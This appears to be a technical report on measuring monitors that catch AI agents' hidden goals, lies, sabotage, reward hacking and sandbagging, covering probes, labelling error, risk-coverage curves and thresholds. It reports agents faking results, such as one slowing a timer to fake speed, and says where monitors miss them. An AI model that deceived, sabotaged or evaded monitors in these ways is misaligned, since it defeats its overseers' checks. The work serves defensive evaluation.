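Training can give a model a goal that its prompt never mentions. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) tested activation probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One model made up citations when answering questions about AI safety, and another silently assumed that every user was a woman. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from its true denial of a goal it didn't have. A monitor that reads only the text cannot make this distinction, because a false denial from one model can have the same wording as a true denial from another.

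The probe's median ranking score across the eight models was 91%, where guessing would score 50%. At a 2% false alarm rate, it caught a median of only 40% of the false denials. The worst score was 63%, for a model trained to answer math questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish. Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that this model did not believe it had the goal. Once its context included an example of the behavior, the score rose to 93%. If they are right, the labels were wrong, because the training had changed what the model did without changing what it believed about itself, but the low score would still be a problem for an operator who wants to catch the wrong answers.

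They trained the eighth model themselves, to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider while treating free users normally. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers and flagged 2% of its denials to free users. The denials to free users may well be honest, since the model has no such goal in those conversations. Whether a session counts as a positive therefore depends on a single line of the system prompt.

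To make sure their labels were correct, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the false denials that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had also flagged. The probe did not see that reasoning, but the test still includes only lies that the reasoning revealed.

Selecting examples this way can distort comparisons between monitors. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from its monitors, the monitors detected reward hacking about as well as before but got worse at detecting sandbagging. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the code, whereas a deliberately weak attempt can look like an honest one. If a developer uses written reasoning to label examples of sandbagging, a monitor that reads the reasoning will appear more accurate than it would be on a model that doesn't write down its plans.

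### Natural cases

MALT contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 tasks. METR found 103 natural cases of reward hacking among them, and 32 in which the agent gave up with plenty of resources left. It found no natural examples of the more serious kinds of sandbagging, so it added 1,505 runs in which it had prompted the behavior.

Natural cases have realistic motives and settings, but the way people find them biases the sample. METR looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used a model to classify transcripts. People then reviewed every positive, which removes false positives but does not recover cases that the search missed. METR warns that the frequencies in MALT are not meaningful base rates.

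Its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at a 5% false alarm rate. This gap could come entirely from how much evidence each behavior leaves, rather than from the reward hacking being natural and the sandbagging mostly prompted. With only about 100 natural cases, sampling error is also around six or seven percentage points in either direction. Some misses were blatant. In one run, the agent slowed the clock that timed its program, so the program seemed to run 1,000 times faster, and a monitor gave the run a suspicion score of 0.

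*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* reports that the ranking score fell from 99.3% on the ControlArena transcripts to 93.9% on agents that cheated at programming tasks. The drop reflects both a new kind of misbehavior and the researchers' use of the ControlArena transcripts to pick their best monitor. It doesn't measure the difference between natural and prompted behavior, because the cheating was prompted too.

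The best evidence that constructed examples can prepare a monitor for natural ones comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. They asked models developed in China politically sensitive questions, which these models sometimes answer falsely without being told to lie. Probes trained on constructed falsehoods distinguished the false answers from truthful ones with a ranking score of at least 98% on every model but the smallest. However, the researchers tested the probes only on answers that a judge model had rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which left out the hard cases. None of these experiments ran the same monitor on natural and prompted cases of the same behavior, so it is still unknown how much a monitor's performance differs between the two.

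### FIBS, a large set of constructed falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI trained their probes on a new data set, FIBS. It contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts have a falsehood in the final answer. About three quarters of the transcripts take a conversation from an existing data set and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply that is either true or false. Most of the rest come from games in which models deceive each other or from prompts that push a model to lie.

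A transcript is labeled a knowing falsehood if the final answer asserts something the model believes to be false, whether or not the model means to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three grounds for attributing a belief to a model: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model reliably states it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or the model must have learned it in order to do well in training. The FIBS labels rest on the conversation or on well-known facts, so they apply to any competent model.

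To detect sabotage, the probe needs a statement that could be false, so the researchers add a question after each step of an agent's work, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The reply "No" is a lie if the agent has been sabotaging the task, so they compare the probe's score for "No" with its score for "Yes".

They tested this on 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena and 628 system administration tasks from BashArena, two simulated settings where some agents had a hidden side task. The best probes reached ranking scores of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read the agent's actions as text. The difference is much larger at a fixed false alarm rate. The table gives recall (the share of sabotage steps flagged) on BashArena, with each threshold set to flag at most 1% of benign steps.

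| Agent | Probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Agent's own model as monitor | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% | No usable threshold |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% | No usable threshold |

GPT-6.1 Sol rated suspicion from 0 to 100 and often answered 100. Between 4.6% and 11.9% of benign steps either received that score or triggered a provider block, which the researchers counted as 100. Even the strictest possible threshold therefore produced too many false alarms, although the monitor's ranking scores were between 92% and 96%. When Nemotron-3 Ultra monitored itself, 1.03% of benign steps scored 100, which narrowly exceeded the false-alarm limit. A limit of 1.1% would have allowed a usable threshold.

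On SHADE-Arena, however, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged more of Kimi K3's sabotage steps than any probe did at the same 1% limit.

These figures are for single steps, and false alarms add up over a session. The Qwen agent's honest BashArena episodes had about 78 steps each, so with a 1% false alarm rate per step, up to about half of the episodes could contain a false alarm. Recall for whole sessions could also be higher than the recall in the table, because one flagged step is enough to catch a session.

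The test conditions also favored the probes in ways that real use would not. The researchers set each threshold on the same steps they used to measure recall. On BashArena they asked about "a hidden side task", because a more general question caused too many false alarms, and that wording matches how they had made the positives. The agents' system prompts also contained the side task, and the text monitors could not see those prompts. A probe may partly be detecting that the agent is following an instruction to do a side task, and an agent with its own motive for sabotage would have no such instruction.

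### How far FIBS answers the labelling critique

Hollinsworth and colleagues reply to Smith and colleagues that looking for statements a model knows are false avoids many, but not all, of the labelling problems. This approach does remove the need to prove intent, but Smith and colleagues had already considered it and argued that role-play and changed beliefs would still cause problems.

The FIBS labelling instructions treat false statements as untruthful even in role-play, so a lie told in a game of Werewolf counts the same as a lie told to a user. This rule makes the labels consistent, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of lie are represented similarly inside the model.

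Changed beliefs remain a problem in some of the tests. In one, the researchers asked a model a question neutrally to establish what it believed, then added a misleading hint and counted a changed answer as a lie. This assumes that the hint changed only what the model said, not what it believed, which the Qwen experiment gives reason to doubt.

The definition also leaves out true but misleading statements. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini sabotaged the experiment, then reported that the run had completed successfully and did not mention the zeros. Under the FIBS rules, such a report could count as truthful. A direct question can expose the omission, as it did when the project lead asked about unreported changes, but the monitor's operator has to know roughly what to ask.

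### What a small labelling error does

Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in FIBS are wrong. They treated the verdicts of another model, Claude Fable 5, as correct, so the estimate doesn't include that model's own errors. Their label filter had also discarded more than half of the 455,899 transcripts they started with. An operator who labels real traffic can't drop doubtful sessions this way, and would probably make more errors.

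In a balanced sample, an error rate of 0.74% hardly matters. At the prevalence in the running example it is disastrous:

| Sample | Real positives labelled positive | Benign sessions labelled positive | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 positives and 1,000 benign sessions | 993 | 7 | 99.3% |
| One month of the running example | 99 | 7,399 | 1.3% |

Suppose the company used these labels to test a monitor that catches 80% of actual positives. Its measured recall would be about 79% on the balanced sample but only about 2% on the month of real traffic. This is because nearly all the sessions labelled positive in the real traffic are benign, and the monitor correctly passes most of them.

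It helps to have a second person check every session labelled positive, which is feasible because there are only about 7,500. If the second reviewer has the same error rate and makes independent mistakes, about 64% of the remaining positives are real. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a session that looks like sabotage to one reviewer will often look like sabotage to the next. In BashArena, 610 of the 628 tasks involve a database that the agent can reach only by changing the firewall's list of permitted addresses, and disabling the firewall is one of the side tasks. The judge model wrongly or doubtfully reported sabotage in only 0.13% of its checks on the honest Qwen agent, nearly always because of the firewall, but these reports were spread over 149 of the 626 honest episodes. The test results were unaffected because the researchers counted every step of an honest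 episode as benign, but an operator labelling real sessions doesn't know which ones are honest.

Labeling errors also matter when positives end up among the benign examples. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumes to be benign but has not reviewed, and METR expects 6% of those labels to be wrong. That is nearly 500 runs, several times the number of natural reward hacking cases METR confirmed. If all of them were reward hacking and a monitor caught 87%, those correct flags alone would be counted as a 5.2% false alarm rate on the unreviewed runs. An operator with a 5% limit on false alarms would then raise the threshold and miss more positives. METR avoided this by testing its monitors only on runs that people had reviewed.

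### Tuning on constructed positives

A developer who tunes a monitor on constructed positives should group them into families, by the type of misbehavior and the way they were made, and hold out whole families for testing. The developer chooses the thresholds on all families but one, measures the miss rate on the one left out, and repeats this for each family. The usual random split puts near-copies of the same scenario on both sides, so the test mostly measures whether the monitor recognizes scenarios it was tuned on.

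Recall for the worst family should be reported alongside the average. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of positives in four families and 20% in a fifth. Its average recall is 80%, the same as in the running example. If next month's 100 positives resemble the fifth family, the monitor will miss 80 of them instead of 20. The developer can lower the pass threshold until recall for the worst family is acceptable, then count the extra reviews this requires. If there are more than reviewers can handle, the monitor doesn't cover that behavior, and the operator needs another way to detect it.

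The worst family's low recall may be partly due to chance. If eight families each have 20 positives and a true recall of 80%, the lowest measured recall will be 65% or less about half the time. The developer should therefore report the number of positives in each family. A firm guarantee on a family's recall requires far more than 20.

New families may be more useful for testing than for training. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 39,000 transcripts, taking the transcripts from 28 families instead of 14 changed the average ranking score on SHADE-Arena by at most half a percentage point. Adding transcripts helped more consistently.

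The benign sessions in the tuning sample should come from real traffic, because simulated honest runs may not include the odd but harmless behavior that causes false alarms. People should check the sessions that score highest. Any natural positives are best kept for a final check. If they score clearly lower than constructed positives of the same type, the pass threshold is too high. Even a handful of cases can reveal a large gap.

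## Drawing and reading the risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves across the whole range of scores. Researchers who study abstention usually compare classifiers by this curve or the area under it. This method works much better for classes of similar size than for rare misbehavior.

### A curve from ten cases

To draw the curve, a developer takes labelled test cases, lets the classifier choose a label for each, and sorts the cases by confidence, highest first. The developer then pretends that the classifier decides only the top case, then the top two, and so on to the end of the list. Each step gives one coverage and one selective risk. Here is the calculation for ten invented cases, three of them errors:

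| Cases decided | Lowest confidence | Newest decision | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors ÷ all ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0/1 = 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Wrong | 20% | 1/2 = 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Right | 30% | 1/3 = 33% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.91 | Right | 40% | 1/4 = 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.86 | Right | 50% | 1/5 = 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.80 | Right | 60% | 1/6 = 17% | 10% |
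| 8 | 0.70 | One right, one wrong | 80% | 2/8 = 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.62 | Right | 90% | 2/9 = 22% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 3/10 = 30% | 30% |

The curve has no point at 70% coverage because two cases share a confidence of 0.70, and no threshold can separate them. Software that sorts the cases and ignores ties adds a point there, with a risk of either 14% or 29% depending on which case comes first in the file. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that coverage moves in equal steps only if there are no ties. For a language model that gives most of its answers one of three scores, the true curve may have only a few points.

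The right end of the curve is the error rate without abstention, here 30%, which doesn't depend on the confidence scores. The left end depends on a single case, so it is always 0% or 100%, and the next few points are nearly as unreliable.

### The area under the curve

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. For the ten cases it is 0.247, counting the 25% risk at the tie once for each tied case. Breaking the tie by file order would give 0.237 or 0.251, depending on the order. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the curve, which starts at one case rather than zero. That method gives 0.253 here, or 0.228 without the division. AURC values from different papers are therefore comparable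 only if the papers use the same convention.

Part of the area comes from the classifier's mistakes and part from poor ordering. If the three errors had come last, the AURC would have been 0.065. The excess AURC is the actual AURC minus this value, about 0.18. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compute this gap separately at each level of coverage, which shows where the ordering fails. They find that rescaling the scores does little to close the gap, because it rarely changes the order of the cases.

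In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommended AURC as the main measure for any method that tries to detect a classifier's mistakes. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), who include several of the same researchers, argued against it in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They accept selective risk as a description of one chosen threshold but object to averaging it over all thresholds, because the average gives too much weight to confident errors.

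An early error stays in the count for the rest of the curve, and at first it is divided by a very small number of decided cases. An error in position t out of n adds this much to the AURC:

(1/n) × (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/n)

In the ten-case example, the error ranked second by confidence accounts for 77% of the area. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight of each error in this area for a large population. An error with higher confidence than 99% of decisions has a weight of 4.6, while one in the middle of the ranking has 0.69.

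Traub and colleagues propose dividing the errors by all cases, including those the classifier leaves undecided. They call this the generalized risk, and the last column of the table shows it. Its average over all levels of coverage is the AUGRC, which is 0.14 for the ten cases. An error's weight now falls in a straight line with its position, so an error near the top counts about twice as much as one in the middle. For large samples and simple right-or-wrong errors, the AUGRC has a formula:

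AUGRC = (1 − A) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Here acc is accuracy without abstention, and A is the chance that a random correct decision has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The AUGRC improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same, but the AURC does not always improve. Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10, and the one with higher acc and higher A had the worse AURC. This was due to a few confident errors out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

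In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six image data sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which scores were in the top three on five of the six. The rankings were stable when the test data were resampled, so the changes came from the choice of measure, not chance.

Later researchers have not settled on one measure. Zhou and colleagues mention the criticism but do not answer it, and they treat AURC as worth training classifiers to minimize. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both measures.

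A heavy penalty on confident errors makes some sense for a monitor, because a positive that the monitor confidently passes never reaches the second stage. But the CIFAR-10 result suggests that many confident errors will be labelling mistakes, which are especially common relative to real positives when positives are rare. The AUGRC is less sensitive to these mistakes. However, if two confidence scores belong to the same classifier, acc is the same for both and the formula ranks them by A alone. The AUGRC is therefore no more informative about a particular threshold than any other ranking measure.

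Both areas also average over coverage levels that nobody would use. Franc and colleagues point out that AURC estimates the expected risk if someone picked the coverage at random. A company with a million sessions a month can't escalate the 700,000 that 30% coverage would require, so that part of the curve is irrelevant to it. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to the relevant range in such cases.

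### Why the curve fails for rare positives

Restricting the range doesn't fix the main problem, which is that the usual error rate counts a miss and a false alarm equally. In the running example, three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 100% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Raise an alarm on every flag | 100% | 1.00% | 20% |
| Escalate every flag | 98.99% | 0.002% | 20% |

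Passing everything has one hundredth the selective risk of raising an alarm on every flag, and escalating the flags has the lowest selective risk of the three. If the monitor missed half of the positives instead of a fifth, its selective risk would rise to only 0.005%, and the change would be too small to see on an ordinary plot.

The AUGRC has the same weakness. A monitor that passes every session and assigns its confidence at random has an accuracy of 99.99% and an A of 0.5, so the formula gives an AUGRC of 0.0000500. The monitor that raises an alarm on every flag would have an AUGRC of 0.0000502 even with a perfect confidence score, which ranks every error below every correct decision. The useless monitor therefore has the slightly better (lower) AUGRC, and its advantage would be much larger if the other monitor had a realistic confidence score.

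Traub and colleagues acknowledge that plain accuracy is a poor measure when classes are unbalanced, and designed the AUGRC to work with other definitions of error. With the costs used earlier for a miss and a false alarm, the average cost per decided session is 10 for passing everything, 4.0 for raising an alarm on every flag and 2.0 for escalating the flags. These averages rank the policies sensibly but leave out the cost of the reviews, because selective risk covers only the cases the monitor decides. An operator who minimized selective risk without limiting escalation would review almost everything.

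### When one class is barely decided

Abstention can also make a classifier look better by removing most of one class from the calculation. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) shows this with records of 37,500 borrowers, 6.7% of whom got into financial distress. A standard rule abstained on the borrowers whose predicted label was least certain. As coverage fell from 99% to about 76%, accuracy on the decided cases rose from 94.2% to 98.0%.

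Only 2.1% of the decided borrowers were in distress, so calling all of them safe would have been 97.9% accurate, and the classifier was barely better than that. These figures imply that it decided about 79% of the borrowers who were not in distress but only 24% of those who were. It also became worse at ranking the decided cases, with its ranking score falling from 0.861 to 0.738.

Pugnana and Ruggieri's own method instead chooses which scores to abstain on so as to improve the ranking. At about 75% coverage, positives remained 6.7% of the decided cases and the ranking score was 0.904. Accuracy was only 93.9%, so someone comparing the two methods by accuracy would have chosen the wrong one. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) note that most earlier comparisons measured only accuracy on the decided cases. They compare 18 methods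 and also record which classes each one abstains on.

A related problem affects conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one with a chosen probability. In this method, *coverage* means how often the set contains the true label, not how often the classifier decides. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) tested the method on 15 unbalanced data sets with an overall coverage target of 90%. Coverage of the rare class averaged only 30.5%. Setting a separate cutoff for each class raised it to 92.2%.

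Pooled figures can also hide the fact that an accuracy target is impossible to meet on rare cases. If a classifier is right on a share p of all cases when it answers every one, and it then answers only a share c, its accuracy on the answered cases cannot exceed p/c, however good its confidence scores are. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to language models that suggest diagnoses. Eight small models put the correct disease first for at most 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. Even if such a model answered only for the 10% of these patients it was surest about, it could be right for at most 46% of them. Likewise, if a million sessions contain 100 positives, a monitor that raises 1,000 alarms cannot have a precision above 10%.

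A monitor should escalate suspicious sessions, so low coverage of positives isn't a fault in itself. In the running example, the monitor that only passes or escalates has a coverage of 99.0% for benign sessions and 20% for positives, and that 20% is its miss rate. If the company adds an alarm threshold that catches 50 of the positives, coverage of positives rises to 70%, but the monitor still misses the same 20. The operator therefore needs to know how many positives the monitor passes, how many it escalates and how many set off alarms.

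### Differences between groups

Cases within a class can also differ. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers on five data sets where they tend to learn a misleading cue. One data set contains chest X-rays of patients who may have fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for devices such as tubes and then miss untreated patients, whom it most needs to find. The researchers grouped the cases in each data set by true label and by whether the cue was present, then measured accuracy on each group as the classifier abstained more.

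As coverage fell, average accuracy rose on all five data sets, but the worst group's accuracy did not always rise. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On three data sets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On CelebA, a set of photographs labelled by hair color, the worst group's accuracy fell steadily because the classifier was most confident on the cases in that group that it got wrong.

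To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which equals the classifier's confidence if it is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A classifier that abstains below confidence τ is right on cases with margins above τ and wrong on those with margins below −τ. If F is the cumulative distribution of the margins, accuracy on the decided cases is:

[1 − F(τ)] / [F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)]

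"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" proves that for a common type of symmetric distribution, including the bell curve, abstaining more raises accuracy if accuracy without abstention is at least 50% and lowers it otherwise. Abstention therefore makes accuracy worse for a group that the classifier mostly gets wrong, even as overall accuracy improves.

This result applies only partly to a rare class of positives. The groups in these experiments were hard because they lacked a cue, and rarity alone may have a different effect. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) cut one of ten image classes to about one case in 900. With ordinary training, the classifier was least confident about the rare class and abstained on it first, and its most confident answers on that class were mostly correct. This changed only under training with strong privacy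 protection, when its most confident answers on the rare class were often wrong.

Jones and colleagues studied classifiers that abstain when neither label is clearly more likely. A monitor that only passes or escalates instead sends the most suspicious sessions to review, so lowering its pass threshold cannot increase the number of misses.

The difference between kinds of positive does carry over. If a monitor learned to recognize sabotage from agents that mention their instructions, it may give very low scores to agents that don't. Suppose again that flagging 5% of benign sessions instead of 1% catches ten more positives. If all ten come from agents that mention their instructions, the overall miss rate halves, but the monitor catches no more of the agents that don't.

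Jones and colleagues reduced the disparities by training classifiers to minimize error on the worst-performing group. This requires group labels on the training data, and a developer with only a few real positives will have those labels mainly for constructed examples.

### What to plot instead

A better plot for a monitor shows the miss rate against the share of sessions escalated, with the share on a logarithmic horizontal axis because most practical choices are below 10%. With positives this rare, the share escalated is almost equal to the false alarm rate, so the plot is nearly the same as a standard ROC curve (recall against false alarm rate) turned upside down. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) prefers the risk–coverage curve to the ROC curve partly because coverage determines how much expensive work the second stage does. That reason no longer applies when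 the false alarm rate already shows the workload.

The table gives the points of such a plot for the running example. **All the scores behind it are invented.** The table assumes that the monitor never raises alarms by itself, that reviewers make no mistakes, and that a miss costs 100,000 and a review 10. The miss rates come from an imaginary test on 50 positives, and the intervals are exact 95% confidence intervals, calculated separately for each threshold.

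| Sessions escalated (benign coverage) | Positives missed in the test | Miss rate (coverage of positives) | 95% interval | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (99.9%) | 23 of 50 | 46% | 32–61% | 4.6 million |
| 1% (99%) | 10 of 50 | 20% | 10–34% | 2.1 million |
| 2% (98%) | 8 of 50 | 16% | 7–29% | 1.8 million |
| 5% (95%) | 5 of 50 | 10% | 3–22% | 1.5 million |
| 10% (90%) | 4 of 50 | 8% | 2–19% | 1.8 million |
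| 20% (80%) | 2 of 50 | 4% | 0.5–14% | 2.4 million |

The lowest cost is at 5%, but the interval there runs from 3% to 22%, so the monthly cost could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.7 million. Benign coverage is much more certain because the company can measure it on hundreds of thousands of ordinary sessions. A plot without intervals would make the two estimates look equally reliable.

To compare two thresholds, the operator should count the positives that one catches and the other misses, because the test uses the same 50 positives for every row. Raising the share escalated from 1% to 5% catches five more, which is 10% of the positives, with an interval of 3 to 22%. That would save between 0.3 and 2.2 million a month for 0.4 million in extra reviews, so the change is very likely worthwhile. Going from 5% to 10% catches only one more. The saving could be anywhere from almost nothing to about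 1.1 million, for 0.5 million in reviews, so the test doesn't show whether that change is worthwhile.

The plot can also show each family of test positives as a separate line. With five families of ten positives each, a family with two misses has a miss rate of 20%, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. Intervals this wide will overlap for nearly every pair of families, but a family with eight misses out of ten will still stand out.

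## Choosing a threshold from a limited sample

If an operator sets a limit, such as missing at most 10% of positives, and moves the threshold until the error rate in a labelled tuning sample reaches it, the error rate in real use will exceed the limit about half the time.

### Why a threshold that fits the sample fails in use

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, drawn from two overlapping bell curves, so they knew the true error rates. In each data set they chose the lowest threshold that kept the sample's false alarm rate at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true rate of false alarms below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

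The method fails because it leaves no margin for sampling error. If the benign cases in the sample happen to score slightly lower than usual, the threshold ends up too low and causes too many false alarms. If they score slightly higher, which is about equally likely, the threshold ends up too high.

A small sample makes this slightly worse. Suppose a company has 50 positives and raises its pass threshold until the monitor misses five of them. The probability that the true miss rate is above 10% is then 62%.

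### The order-statistic rule

Tong and colleagues calculate how much margin to leave. They use Neyman–Pearson classification, in which the operator sets a firm limit on the more serious type of error and then minimizes the other. For most monitors the more serious error is a miss, so the derivation below uses positives, but it works the same way for false alarms.

Let α be the highest acceptable miss rate, and let q be the score that a share α of all positives fall below. A pass threshold meets the limit if and only if it is at or below q. The operator doesn't know q but has n positives held out from the monitor's training. The operator sorts them by score and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest, so that the monitor passes k − 1 of them.

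This threshold is above q only if fewer than k of the n positives score below q. Each positive has a probability α of doing so, which gives a binomial sum:

P(miss rate > α) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k − 1

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The operator picks the largest k for which the sum is at most δ, the accepted risk that the miss rate exceeds the limit. With δ = 0.05, the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is within the limit. The rule works however the scores are distributed and however good the monitor is, but a poor monitor gets a low threshold and sends many more sessions to review.

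The safest choice is k = 1, which sets the threshold at the lowest-scoring positive. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)ⁿ. If even this is above δ, the sample is too small to support any threshold. The minimum sample is therefore:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The table gives this minimum at 95% confidence. It also shows how many random sessions the company in the running example would have to collect to get that many cases of each kind.

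| Limit on the error rate | Cases needed | Sessions to collect, for a limit on false alarms | Sessions to collect, for a limit on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 | 290,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 59 | 590,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299 | 3.0 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,995 | 30 million |

A limit on false alarms requires benign cases, and the company's ordinary, unlabelled traffic supplies 2,995 of them in about two hours. A limit on misses requires the same number of positives. At 10 per review, finding even 59 positives in random traffic would cost 5.9 million, more than the monthly total for any of the sensible policies considered earlier. Most developers will use constructed positives instead, so the guarantee will cover real misbehavior only if that misbehavior resembles the constructed cases.

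The positives also have to be independent of each other. Lynch and colleagues recorded 11 covert runs in one scenario, but these count for little more than a single case if the monitor will face many kinds of sabotage.

With the minimum sample of 59 positives, a single case sets the threshold, so one unusual positive, or one benign session mislabeled as positive, could send a large share of traffic to review. With 93 positives, the monitor can miss one and the operator can still guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, and with 124 it can miss two.

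The operator also can't use the same positives to choose the best of several monitors without adjusting δ. If each of ten monitors has a 5% chance of breaking its limit, the chance that the chosen one does so could be as high as 50%. Dividing δ by ten corrects for this but raises the minimum number of positives for a 5% limit from 59 to 104. The guarantee still holds with tied scores if the monitor passes only sessions that score strictly below the threshold, though a coarse scale can make the review queue much longer.

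### When there are too few positives

The easiest remedy is to accept a weaker guarantee. At 90% confidence, for instance, the minimum sample for a 5% limit falls from 59 to 45. Tong and colleagues applied this kind of guarantee to predicting whether a government will begin a mass killing in the following year. Only 60 of their 6,365 records preceded a mass killing, and they needed half of those to train the classifier. With the best of three methods, they could limit the share of missed mass killings to about 20% at 90% confidence, while raising a false alarm on up to 40% of the other records.

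Another remedy is to assume a shape for the distribution of scores. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, consider a lung cancer data set with 31 patients who had the rarer of two cancers, fewer than the 59 needed without such an assumption to limit the error rate on that class to 5% with 95% confidence. They assume that the measurements in both classes follow bell curves of the same shape, which lets them calculate a threshold without a minimum sample size.

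Assuming that the positives' scores follow a bell curve is risky for a monitor. The pass threshold depends on the lowest-scoring positives, and a small sample contains too few of them to check whether the curve is right there. Different kinds of positives may also form separate clusters of scores. If one rare kind scores very low, a single bell curve fitted to all the positives could badly underestimate how many the monitor will miss.

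### Guarantees on average and with high probability

Conformal risk control needs fewer cases but gives a weaker guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to monitors that score a language model's output step by step and raise an alarm as soon as one score crosses a threshold λ, and compares it with a stricter method based on a confidence bound. The paper's scores measure safety, so a low score triggers the alarm. The formulas below reverse this, so a high score is suspicious.

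Let ε be the limit on false alarms, and let R̂(λ) be the share of n benign tuning cases that set off an alarm at threshold λ. Conformal risk control chooses the lowest λ that satisfies:

[n/(n + 1)] × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

If k of the n cases set off an alarm, the left side equals (k + 1)/(n + 1). The method therefore adds one imaginary false alarm to the sample as a safety margin. The resulting guarantee is:

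E[R(λ)] ≤ ε

R(λ) is the true false alarm rate, and E is the average over all the tuning samples the operator might have drawn. An unlucky sample can still produce a threshold whose true false alarm rate exceeds the limit.

The stricter method calculates an upper confidence bound U(λ, n, δ) on the true rate and chooses the lowest λ for which U(λ, n, δ) ≤ ε. This guarantees:

P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

To limit misses instead, the operator applies the same formulas to positives only and chooses the highest λ that satisfies them. The table compares the methods for a company with 50 positives and a 10% limit on misses. The last column uses the invented scores from the earlier plot of miss rate against share escalated.

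| Method | Misses allowed among the 50 | Expected true miss rate | Chance that it exceeds 10% | Sessions escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the limit in the sample | 5 | 11.8% | 62% | Up to 5% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9.8% | 43% | Up to 10% |
| 95% confidence | 1 | 3.9% | 3% | Over 20% |

An average guarantee suits an operator who tunes many monitors and cares about their combined error rate. A company with one monitor draws only one sample. With conformal risk control, it has a 43% chance of missing more than 10% of positives and a 5% chance of missing more than about 17%. High confidence in staying within the 10% limit requires more than 200,000 reviews a month. If the company accepts a 20% limit instead, it can allow five misses among the 50 positives in its sample at 95% confidence and escalate no more than 5% of sessions.

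The number of positives needed also depends on the confidence bound. The common Hoeffding bound adds √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) to the error rate in the sample. Even if the monitor misses none of its tuning positives, this bound requires 738 of them to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, while the order-statistic rule requires 59. For a miss rate of at most 1%, the numbers are over 18,000 and 299.

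Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compares bounds for language models that extract names, answer questions and classify text, using 716 combinations of model, data set, score and limit. At strict limits, Hoeffding's bound gave a valid threshold for 51 of them, a bound that accounts for the variance of the errors for 72, and a test based on sequential betting for 80. Rules of thumb for abstaining, which carry no guarantee, exceeded their limits in 7.5 to 12.5% of settings. When each outcome is either right or wrong, as when counting misses, the operator can use the exact binomial calculation instead of an approximate bound.

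### How the two methods performed

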